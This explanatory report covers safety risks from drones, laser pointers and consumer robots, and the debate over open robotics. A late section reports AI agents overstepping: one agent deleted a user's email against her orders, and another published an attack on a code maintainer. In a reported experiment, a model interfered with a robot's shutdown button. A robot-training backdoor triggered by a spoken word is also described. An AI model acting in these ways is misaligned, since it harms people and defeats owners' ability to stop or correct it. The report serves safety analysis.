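Far more trouble comes from people who mean no harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes reports of drones near airports every quarter. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 601 reports for April to June 2026, compared with 320 for the three months before. The increase is almost certainly seasonal, since people fly drones more in good weather and the same months of 2025 produced 617 reports. There were 1,757 reports in the year to June 2026, about 146 a month. The long-term trend isn't obviously upward, since the last quarter of 2019 had 382 reports and the last quarter of 2025 had 304.

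A reported drone sighting doesn't necessarily mean there was a near miss, and some of the objects reported aren't drones. Most reports are based on a glimpse of something small from a fast-moving cockpit. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone on the approach to Newark, but the FAA and police found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

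The most useful detail in the FAA's records of near misses is whether the pilot had to swerve. One pilot had to at 2,000 feet near Battle Creek, Michigan. Another, at 4,000 feet, saw a black drone to one side and carried on. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety. It warns that its reports are not a random sample, and that near misses can seem concentrated in one area merely because pilots there know about the system. Counts like these can show a seasonal pattern or a sudden change, but not the true number of close calls.

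Collisions leave better evidence. On 9 January 2025, as wildfires burned around Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica. The FAA had banned drones near the fires. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres towards the Palisades Fire and lost sight of it before it hit a Canadian firefighting plane with two people on board, according to his plea agreement, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The plane landed safely with a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing.

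The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, a small consumer model, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). The collision put the plane out of service for four days and briefly halted all aerial firefighting at the Palisades Fire, as Flying reported in *Pilot of Drone That Grounded Blaze-Battling ‘Super Scooper’ Pleads Guilty*. A judge sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The head of Quebec's air service told the court that a hit on an engine or the cockpit windshield could have caused a fatal crash.

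Akemann, a games developer with a doctorate in mathematics, wanted to see whether a friend's house had burned down. According to his lawyer, quoted in Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), he didn't know he had hit anything and assumed the drone had come down by itself or struck a tree. His intelligence and good intentions didn't stop the flight from taking a firefighting plane away from people who needed it while the city was burning. The same flight over an empty beach would have harmed nobody.

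A very similar collision had happened earlier, in September 2017, when a hobbyist near New York flew a drone out of sight and into an Army helicopter 2.5 miles away. He knew that helicopters used the area but not that the FAA had temporarily banned drones there, according to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*. In both cases the drone could fly to places where its owner didn't know what else was in the air. In January 2025 another drone became entangled with a paraglider, whose pilot had to make an emergency landing, and the FAA suspended the drone pilot's licence.

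By mid-July 2026, FBI agents at the football World Cup had seized more than 300 drones and made eight arrests. With so few arrests, most of the owners probably didn't know the rules or didn't care, rather than being dangerous. Officers watching for an attack have to pick it out from hundreds of flights by people who only want to film a stadium.

### Laser pointers

A laser pointer is cheaper than a drone and takes no skill to use. Someone on the ground can dazzle a pilot with a strong one, sometimes badly enough that the pilot can't fly for a while. American pilots reported 9,457 laser strikes in 2022, according to AVweb's *FAA: Laser Strikes Down, Numbers Still Too High*. The FAA gives figures for later years in *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers* (2024), *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025) and *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year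 In a Row* (2026).

| Year | Reported laser strikes | Change | Injuries reported since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,304 | +41% | 313 |
| 2024 | 12,840 | −3% | 328 |
| 2025 | 10,994 | −14% | 337 |

Harsh penalties did not prevent the rise in laser strikes. Congress made aiming a laser at an aircraft a specific federal crime in 2012, with up to five years in prison, but the record year was 2023. A higher fine can't explain the recent fall either, because the FAA's maximum for a single violation was $11,000 both after the record year and after the 2025 decline. The FAA credits the fall to pilots' reports, which show where strikes are common, and to its work with police in those places. That is plausible, though after two years of decline the total is still above the 2022 level.

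Injuries are rare by comparison. The running total rose by nine between the last two announcements, roughly one injury for every 1,200 strikes reported in 2025. None of these strikes came close to Bostrom's idea of a catastrophe, but a pilot dazzled at the wrong moment could crash an aircraft carrying hundreds of people. Thousands of people a year risk other people's lives this way, apparently for fun, and some owners of home robots will be similarly reckless.

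### What autonomy adds

Most of the drones in these cases had a pilot. Autonomy, where the machine steers or decides for itself, changes three things. Hobbyists can already get some of the autonomy behind each change.

Drones now take less skill to fly. Consumer models hold their position in wind, avoid many obstacles, follow a moving person and fly home if they lose the signal. The fast racing drones that soldiers use in Ukraine still take a lot of practice, but Paterson and Khalil expect assisted navigation and object recognition to reduce the practice needed. Operators' mistakes spoiled some of the attacks in van 't Land's collection, so better assistance would probably raise an attacker's chance of success. It should also prevent some accidents, such as beginners flying into trees. It wouldn't have helped Akemann, whose drone worked properly but was flying where it shouldn't have been.

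An autonomous drone can also fly without a radio link. Defenders can jam a link, and police can sometimes trace it to the pilot, so a drone without one is harder to stop and its owner is harder to find. Hobbyists have long been able to plan a route on a map and let the drone fly it. A drone that recognises its surroundings and chooses its own route is much harder to build. Paterson and Khalil say this takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test. The robot-dog experiments showed that AI agents are already good at the coding, so testing will probably remain an obstacle longest. It involves repeatedly flying, crashing and repairing the drone outdoors, where neighbours can see.

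Raia worries about a drone that needs no autonomy because its pilot controls it from another country over the mobile-phone network. As with an autonomous drone, the police would find nobody near the scene to arrest.

Lastly, one person can direct several machines at once. A pilot can steer only one drone at a time, but the operator of a light show flies a hundred or more along paths a computer has planned in advance. Hobbyists can do this with a handful of small drones. Swarms whose members react to events and to one another are still largely limited to armies and research laboratories. Directing many machines at once is a performance effect, because it adds to the damage one capable person can do. It also multiplies mistakes. After a light show in Orlando in December 2024, the FAA suspended a pilot's licence for several safety violations.

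Ground robots depend on autonomy more than drones do. The sky is mostly empty, so fairly simple software was enough to make a drone useful. A robot dog has to cope with doors, stairs and people, which has kept walking robots years behind drones as tools for anyone, including attackers. But much of the gap is in software, and updates could close that part quickly.

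## What harm can a robot do that its owner never intended?

Most of the people known to have been hurt by consumer humanoids were watching a show. Robots dance and perform martial arts in Chinese museums, parks and shopping centres, often with an employee holding the remote control, and several have hit spectators. The owners were businesses, but hobbyists can buy the same machines. As with drones, careless use has so far caused more harm than malicious use.

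### Kicks, slaps and falls

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China. Children were standing close to the robot with no clear barrier between them. The boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries, and his parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, lists it only as a likely G1 and gives no established cause (*Incident 1536*).

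A five-year-old girl was hurt much more badly the previous November, when her kindergarten visited a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. Her mother watched the museum's footage and described it in 第一财经's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026). The robot approached the children under an employee's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. Its foot hit the girl's upper lip, and she lost four baby teeth and needed three stitches. The museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance. According to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a museum official said the operator was still in training, and the company running the museum confirmed that the robot was a Unitree.

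The family asked for 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and turned down the company's offer of 20,000 yuan in humanitarian aid. The two sides settled in late August 2026, within days of the first wave of press reports. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026) adds that the robot had been rehearsing a show not yet open to the public. The museum opened its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident and was still putting on robot shows that August.

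The causes of these accidents vary. In Chengdu in February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had bruising. In March a dancing robot hit a child in the face with its arm in a shopping mall, having failed to detect the child, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). A G1 that was copying its operator's movements kicked him in December 2025, and one news report in the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) blames a technical delay. (The OECD's monitor generates its summaries automatically from press coverage, so the details are less certain than the fact that somebody was hit.)

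A barrier would probably have prevented most of the injuries to spectators. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who can afford a robot can go into this business, because working the remote control takes hardly any experience. His park trains its staff, posts a safety attendant at each show and clears people away before any big movement. But he said no common standard requires this, so it depends on self-discipline.

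None of these accidents happened in a private home. Few homes have a humanoid yet, and an accident in a living room is much less likely to be filmed than one in front of a crowd.

### Is anyone counting?

No government seems to publish a count of injuries from consumer robots. The United States has one of the best-known systems for tracking product injuries, which estimates national totals from a sample of hospitals. CPSC (2026), the country's consumer safety agency, announced in July that it would replace the system by the start of 2027. The existing system draws on about 70 of more than 5,000 emergency departments and includes no hospitals in 14 states.

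A rare new hazard is hard to detect in a sample that small. On average, each hospital in it represents about 70 others. If robots sent 50 Americans to emergency departments in a year, the sample would contain 0.7 cases on average and would have about an even chance of containing none.

The way injuries are classified makes those caused by robots harder to count. The coding manual from CPSC (2020) divides lawn mowers into walk-behind, push and riding models, with no separate class for robotic ones, and puts all vacuum cleaners under a single code. The CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Archived Annual Data* explains that anyone looking for a detail without its own code has to search the written descriptions of individual cases. If a nurse writes only "tripped over vacuum", a researcher can't tell whether the vacuum was moving by itself.

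Press reports describe four spectators hurt by humanoid robots in China between November 2025 and June 2026. If about 20,000 humanoids were in use and each ran for 100 hours a year, they ran for about 1.3 million hours in those eight months. That gives a very rough estimate of three reported injuries per million hours. The 100 hours is a guess, and minor injuries rarely make the news.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that companies will ship about 82,000 humanoids this year, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. At the same rate of injury and use, 82,000 robots would cause about 25 reported injuries a year. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors were involved in 3.1 million American emergency visits in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*. Humanoids cause very few injuries by comparison, and that would still be true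 if the actual number were a hundred times the number reported.

### How hard can a humanoid hit?

Unitree gives the G1's weight as about 35 kilograms. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, or ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules at a brisk walk of 2 metres per second. A fall releases more energy, roughly the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. If that height is 0.7 metres, the energy is 35 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 240 joules. The true figure is slightly lower, because the centre of mass is still several centimetres off the floor when the robot is lying down.

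The person doesn't necessarily absorb all 70 joules. When a robot walks into somebody who is free to move, part of the energy pushes them backwards. The rest, ½μv², compresses the two bodies, where μ is the product of their masses divided by the sum. For an 18-kilogram child, μ is 11.9 kilograms, which gives 24 joules. For a 75-kilogram adult, the figure is 48 joules. Someone with their back against a wall could absorb the full 70.

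The FAA allows people to fly certain small drones over others only if a collision would injure someone no more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. The limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) under tighter restrictions on where the drone flies.

The limit is much lower for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, because it is meant to prevent pain as well as injury. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets the maximum force for a brief contact with the chest at 280 newtons and treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A spring of stiffness k compressed by a force F stores F²/2k of energy, so the limit is equivalent to 1.6 joules.

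| Event or limit | Energy |
|---|---|
| Workplace limit for a brief contact with the chest | 1.6 J |
| FAA limit for drones over people | 15 J |
| 35 kg robot at 2 m/s walks into a child who is free to move | 24 J |
| FAA limit with tighter restrictions | 34 J |
| The same robot walks into an adult who is free to move | 48 J |
| The same robot pins someone against a wall | 70 J |
| The same robot falls over | Up to 240 J |

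By the workplace formula, a 35-kilogram robot would have to slow to about 0.4 metres per second, a fifth of its walking speed in the example, to bump into an adult's chest without exceeding the pain limit. The limits also assume adult workers. Under the specification, designers must prevent contact with the face and head wherever they reasonably can, but two of the three children in the Chinese cases were hit in the face.

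A metal foot can hurt somebody more than a padded chest that hits with the same energy, because the foot concentrates the force on a smaller area. Limbs can also move much faster than the body. If a kicking leg has an effective mass of 3 kilograms and moves at 5 metres per second (both assumed figures), it carries 38 joules even when the robot is standing still. A 75-kilogram adult who trips releases more than twice as much energy as a falling G1, but people are softer than robots and usually try not to land on a child. The most worrying case is probably a robot falling when a toddler or a frail person is on the floor beside it.

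### What a factory has that a home doesn't

About five million industrial robots are in use, many of them far stronger than any humanoid on sale. Factories protect people mainly by keeping them away from the robots. A conventional robot arm works inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it. When a technician has to go inside to teach the robot a movement, it runs at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the technician holds a switch that stops it when released. People who work near the robots are trained, and someone has assessed the risks of each machine in its specific job.

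Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot-safety laboratory, point out that existing rules treat safety as a mechanical problem of preventing forceful collisions. Most jobs that require a robot to touch things therefore still need a fence or something similar. A household robot can't work behind a fence, because it has to do chores such as laundry in the same rooms as people.

Homes are also far less predictable. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells AI training data, says a home robot has to deal with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in collecting failures and learning from them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the accidents at shows support his general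 point. Robots have hit people even during rehearsed dances on flat floors, which are among the easiest tasks for a robot.

A robot that would be impressively reliable in a laboratory can be too unreliable for a home. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes. Nearly all will be harmless, such as dropping a sock, but the owner can't control which ones happen near a baby.

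An emergency stop, which works well in a factory, can cause an accident with a walking robot. It cuts the power, and an arm bolted to the floor then stops moving. A walking robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so without power it falls over and releases its 240 joules. Designers can have it sit or kneel before it shuts down, but that takes a second or two and requires working control software, and a software fault may be the reason somebody hit the stop button.

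### What the safety standards cover

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for "personal care robots". It requires the maker to assess each hazard, including batteries, moving parts, loss of balance and wrong decisions by the robot. The maker should remove a hazard through design if possible. If not, it should add protection, such as a speed limit or a stop function, and warn the user about whatever risk remains.

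The standard excludes toys, flying robots and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. 1X lists Neo's top running speed as 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour. Neo presumably won't run inside a home, but the standard evidently wasn't written with such a fast household robot in mind.

ISO is also preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, which would address the emergency-stop problem. The standard is for industrial robots, so it wouldn't directly apply to a humanoid in a living room. Koetsier reported in October that safety standards for humanoids working without fences were far from ready, although companies expected to start using humanoids that way within 18 months. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and also found that the main standards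 lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

These standards have little effect on robots that their owners built or modified. They are written for manufacturers and are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. An assessment applies to the robot as sold, with its original control software and speed limits. An owner who installs a different controller has a machine that nobody has assessed, even if every part came from a certified product. Someone who prints and assembles a pair of robot legs could follow ISO 13482, but nobody would check whether they had.

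A robot that fully complies with the standards could still do harm that they barely consider. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot hits nobody and exceeds no force limit. Preventing this kind of accident depends on the robot's AI model rather than its motors, because the robot has to predict what a toddler might do with a knife.

### Agents that go further than asked

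Owners increasingly leave such judgements to AI agents, which sometimes do things their owners have told them not to do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described letting OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, go through her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting messages in bulk and kept going despite the orders to stop that she sent from her phone, until she ran to the computer it was running on.

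Yue said this happened because the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task gets long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the order to wait. The same thing could happen to an owner who tells an agent in the morning to keep the robot out of the nursery, then gives it dozens of chores. A limit programmed into the robot's controller is much safer, because a summary can't remove it.

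In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking him. Its anonymous owner later came forward and denied telling it to. The two cases damaged an inbox and a person's reputation, but neither had any physical effect. So far, there seems to be no well-documented case of a personal agent exceeding its owner's instructions and injuring someone.

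An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, came closer. Palisade put a language model in control of a Unitree robot dog, told the model to patrol a room, and fitted a button that would shut the dog down. In three of ten trials with the real robot, the model detected somebody pressing the button and interfered with the shutdown to finish the patrol. Palisade designed the test to provoke this behaviour, and ten trials is a small sample. Still, the result shows that an owner shouldn't rely on a stop button that works through software the agent can edit. A switch that physically disconnects the battery avoids this weakness, although a walking robot will then fall over.

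Misunderstandings will probably be more common than disobedience. In Anthropic's experiment, the robot dog headed for the other team's table while doing exactly what its own team had asked.

### One owner and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

The mistakes described so far each affected one robot, but an accident in February 2026 involved thousands. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his robot vacuum, made by the drone company DJI, with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and to build an app that could communicate with them in the same way. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

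This happened because DJI's servers verified that Azdoufal was a customer but didn't check which vacuum he owned. Vacuums like these connect to the manufacturer's servers, which pass commands and pictures between the machine and its owner's phone. The servers need to check both that the person making a request is a customer and that the vacuum is theirs.

Azdoufal could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. While talking to one journalist, he watched the journalist's vacuum clean the living room, according to Hengesbaugh in *Thought for the week*. He reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it after learning about it.

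In this case the agent did what its owner asked, and he wanted only to play with his own vacuum, not to get into anyone else's. It is hard to say how much difference the AI made. Azdoufal is an engineer and might have managed without it, but he might have decided that a joke with a game controller wasn't worth weeks of work. Lichtenberg points out that tools like Claude Code make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws.

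The accident formula assumes that robots fail separately, and estimates of attacks tend to assume that one capable person uses one robot. Neither assumption holds when robots share a server. Suppose that the 7,000 machines had been humanoids, that the flaw had let an outsider move them, and that one in twenty had a person within reach. A single command sent to all of them could then have made them hit 350 people. A programmer could have sent that command by accident, by forgetting to specify which robot it was for.

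A vacuum cleaner can't do much damage to a person, so the harm here was mainly to privacy. But a takeover can also make money for the attacker, which most physical attacks don't. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on cybersecurity, imagines criminals who threaten to turn off customers' thermostats in winter unless the manufacturer pays. Criminals could threaten a robot maker in the same way without any grudge against the owners, and more people would probably try that than would attack strangers for its own sake.

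The central server also made the flaw easy to repair, because DJI could fix it for everyone at once without waiting for 7,000 owners to install anything. Azdoufal hadn't created the flaw, and anyone else who looked closely enough could have found it. DJI was lucky that a curious owner did, and so learned of it from a journalist rather than an extortionist. People may have found other flaws and kept them to themselves, and nobody can count those.

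### Hijacked robots

A flaw in the robots themselves takes longer to fix. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree models, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. It let someone nearby take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within radio range on its own. The researchers said they went public after months of trying to get Unitree to address the flaw. Unitree then announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out as updates, which protect only the robots that receive them.

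In December 2025, researchers from the Chinese security company DARKNAVY took over a humanoid robot on stage at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai. They used it to take over a second robot that wasn't connected to the internet, and had a hijacked robot knock down a dummy. The second takeover suggests that keeping a robot offline, though sensible, isn't enough to protect it if a hijacked robot can get close.

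Researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference, showed in October 2026 that someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a robot without breaking into it, by tampering with a small part of the data used to train it. The robot works normally until it hears a certain word. In their test, it then attacked an imitation human hand with a knife. One of the researchers said the threat "can be fatal". Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that the attack succeeded nearly every time across various robot models and that the robot's main programming looked normal in security checks.

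That goes further than the evidence, since the victim was a model hand and the researchers had staged the whole situation. The method should still worry hobbyists more than most other robot owners, because many hobbyists teach their robots with recordings and control models shared by strangers. If someone poisoned a popular recording or model, everyone who used it would install the hidden behaviour themselves, and repairing the manufacturer's servers wouldn't help. The same researchers are working on defences.

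Researchers controlled all these demonstrations, and there are no reports of criminals using a hijacked humanoid to hurt someone. Criminals would gain little from such attacks now, because humanoids are few and scattered.

Manufacturers also have to decide whether to keep their robots permanently connected. Alt and colleagues note that robots spread across thousands of homes are hard to shut down or correct, and that without a connection someone may have to visit each one. But a permanent connection also gives intruders a way in. Most manufacturers will probably keep their robots connected, partly because they want to sell new features and collect data, so the security of that connection matters a great deal.

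### What European law will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost everything companies sell in the EU that contains software, including robots. It became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The rule covers products already on sale. It wouldn't necessarily have covered the DJI flaw, because a customer who finds a flaw by accident and reports it isn't exploiting it in the legal sense.

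The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them against unauthorised access, and give outsiders a way to report problems. They will also have to provide free security updates for the product's expected lifetime, normally at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law treats a manufacturer's servers as part of the product if the product can't function without them, so a missing ownership check like DJI's would count as a defect in the vacuum cleaner.

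Most robots sold before that date will never have to meet the design requirements. They could stay in people's homes for years, and the early models are likely to be the least secure.

Hobbyists are also largely outside the law's scope. It applies to products supplied commercially, so a person who builds a robot for their own use has no duties under it. An owner who replaces the software on a bought robot may even lose the law's protection, because the manufacturer's security updates may no longer install, or may erase the owner's work if they do. Many such owners will turn the updates off.

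## Does publishing robot designs and software openly raise or lower the risk?

Hobbyists usually start with work that others have published for free, such as printable robot legs, flight-control programs and recordings for training a robot. In December 2025, Righetti and Boulanin argued in a robotics magazine that this openness makes robots easier to misuse. Six months later, Steven Palma, the technical lead of Hugging Face's LeRobot project, reached the opposite conclusion in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026).

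### The case for holding some things back

Ludovic Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin studies military AI at a peace research institute in Stockholm. They write that very few groups other than states can make a nuclear or biological weapon, but that a mobile weapon based on open designs and shop-bought parts is "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". In a shorter version of their argument for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, they add that harm from misused robotics research is probably more likely than harm from misused nuclear or biological research.

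A higher chance of harm doesn't mean the harm would be greater, and "any motivated individual" is too strong, because most of the people who plotted drone attacks in peaceful countries had a motive and still failed. But the general worry is well founded, since armies and armed groups have already used open flight software for military purposes.

Biology also has safeguards that robotics lacks. The servers where biologists post papers before peer review screen them for material that could endanger public health, and companies that make DNA to order commonly ask customers who they are and what they want it for. Righetti and Boulanin find no specific regulation and little guidance for roboticists, who have no incentive to assess the risks before uploading code and aren't taught to do so at most universities.

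Righetti and Boulanin judge how risky a publication is on two scales, maturity and expertise. Maturity is how close the work is to something that runs, from a theoretical paper to a tested and documented software package. Expertise is how much a person would have to know to use the work to cause harm. They compare an open-source surgical robot with drone flight software. Someone could hurt people with either, but the flight software is easier to misuse directly, and it can do harm on a larger scale because it makes a machine mobile.

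AI agents can make a program's rating on the expertise scale go out of date after its release. Righetti and Boulanin note that even experts struggle to reuse poorly tested or documented code. The robot-dog experiments showed that agents are good at this kind of work. A beginner may now be able to run a program that only specialists could get running in 2025.

Righetti and Boulanin make four proposals:

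- Universities should teach misuse and cybersecurity within ordinary robotics courses.
- Funders, journals and conferences should require or reward risk assessments.
- The robotics community should moderate high-risk material, by screening papers before publication and asking people who want certain code to identify themselves and state its purpose.
- It should also agree on red lines, meaning uses it rejects outright, and write them into licences so that publishers have grounds to withhold updates or sue.

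They think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and they worry that companies or governments could use screening as a pretext for this. They want the robotics community to run any screening itself, under clear rules.

### The case for openness

Palma argues that the hard part of building robots is getting the motors, batteries, factories and industrial experience, which can't be downloaded as software can. Withholding code therefore makes that part no harder, and mostly hampers the people who study the risks. He thinks controls belong at physical chokepoints, meaning steps that every builder must go through and where someone can check or refuse them.

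He also argues that outsiders find faults that a company misses or hides. He points to cryptography, where ciphers that anyone could inspect and attack prevailed over secret ones.

He worries most about a few companies controlling the robots in homes, farms and hospitals. These companies would keep their software secret, make updates compulsory and run everything through a central service. A failure or policy change at that service would affect every robot that relied on it. Robots would also send floor plans and private conversations to company databases on terms that their owners couldn't properly examine.

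Palma works on an open project and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his arguments can be checked.

### Is hardware a real chokepoint?

Palma borrows the idea of a chokepoint from biology. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, propose screening and logging every synthesised genetic sequence so that investigators could trace a new threat to its source. They say scientists could still share their methods. Their editorial supports Palma's general idea. He also implies that screening works better than limits on publication, but the editorial doesn't show this, and biologists use some of both.

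Screening orders suits DNA because, as the Washington think tank IFP explains in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. A seller can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens. Even this check needs updating. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands of synthetic variants got past it before a team improved the software.

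An order for a motor reveals much less. The seller learns who is buying but can't tell whether the motor will go into a robot, a camera mount or a garden gate. Robot parts also sell in large numbers. Silvio Revelli, who runs a company that makes robot lawn mowers, reports in *Every connected robot is a dual-use device* that one Chinese manufacturer shipped 185,500 lidar sensors to robotics customers in the first quarter of 2026. Companies shipped 2.34 million robot mowers in the first half of 2025, or nearly 13,000 a day. If one buyer in a million meant harm and a check wrongly flagged 1% of honest buyers, it would flag about 10,000 honest people for every attacker.

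Palma's colleagues at Hugging Face are trying to make hardware less of an obstacle. Three weeks before his essay, the company announced its $2,500 printable legs, and his profile there lists the announcement among his publications. The announcement describes expensive and closed hardware as a bottleneck for open robotics and offers the legs as a way around it. Hardware still slows down people who start from parts, but not someone who buys a finished robot dog. For that buyer, any chokepoint would be the sale of the whole robot, not of its motors.

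The availability of cheap commercial drones weakens Righetti and Boulanin's case. They acknowledge that these drones were the main reason Ukrainian soldiers could improvise as they did, and that open software came second. DJI, which dominates the consumer market, doesn't publish its flight software, yet armed groups have used consumer drones for years. Open code therefore probably adds little risk when a shop-bought machine already does what the attacker wants. It adds more when it provides abilities that consumer products lack, such as coordinating a swarm.

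### Does the comparison with cryptography hold?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined a similar comparison after OpenAI delayed the release of a language model in 2019. Critics of the delay had argued, as computer-security researchers often do, that disclosing a danger helps people defend against it.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this is often true of software flaws. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. An attacker might well have found the flaw without help. Drones are harder to defend against because they can reach many points on a building by many routes, and in 2020 there was no cheap and effective way to stop them. Publishing better navigation software therefore helps drone pilots immediately without giving building owners a defence they can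 install.

The precedent of cryptography supports openness as a defence against takeovers, where a robot has a flaw that somebody can repair. It is of little help in judging the risk of deliberate misuse. A robot that follows a stranger because its owner told it to is working correctly, so there is no flaw to patch. If a published control program turns out to be dangerous, its publisher can't recall the copies or the robots that run them.

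According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it themselves. AI agents let less skilled people use published code, which makes publishing riskier. But agents also write code, so someone who can't get a program can ask an agent for a new one, which makes withholding it less useful. Withholding a short program, like the one Opus 4.7 wrote for the robot dog, would now achieve very little. Trained control models are harder to replace, because making one takes recordings or long simulations as well as code. If publishers withhold anything, a trained model is likely to be a better choice than a program.

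Trained models are also harder to inspect than ciphers. Revelli points out that anyone can read every number in an open model without learning what the model will do. He recommends proprietary models, which his company uses, but the hidden behaviour that researchers planted in a robot supports his objection. Outsiders can test an open model as often as they like, but if only a certain word triggers a behaviour, they will miss it unless they happen to try that word.

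### Have closed robots been safer?

LeRobot is an awkward example for Palma. In December 2025, an outsider reported a critical flaw that could let an intruder take over the computer running a robot's control model. The team acknowledged the risk in January. A second researcher independently found the flaw and published it in April, when it was still unpatched, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. The project's code, which nearly 24,000 people had bookmarked, contained notes instructing an automated checker to ignore the problem. Palma said then that security in real-world use "hasn't been a strong focus until now", because people had mainly used LeRobot for research.

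The developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) doesn't mention the fix, but OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, lists only earlier versions as affected. If the new version contains the fix, it took about seven months. Outsiders found the fault, as Palma would predict, but the developers didn't repair it quickly.

Unitree's closed robots have not done obviously better. After the discovery of a hidden way into an older robot dog, the company said that newer models such as the Go2 were more secure, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). But the Go2 was among the models with the flaw that Makris and Finisterre published that September. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and it stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets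 of Unitree Robots*. Unitree announced fixes nine days after the researchers went public.

Unitree responded much better in 2026. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found two ways to take over a G1 robot, one of which relied partly on a flaw in Unitree's servers. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Unitree repaired the servers in about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The faults inside the robot will take longer to fix. A closed manufacturer can evidently fix faults quickly when it chooses to and the faults are on its own servers.

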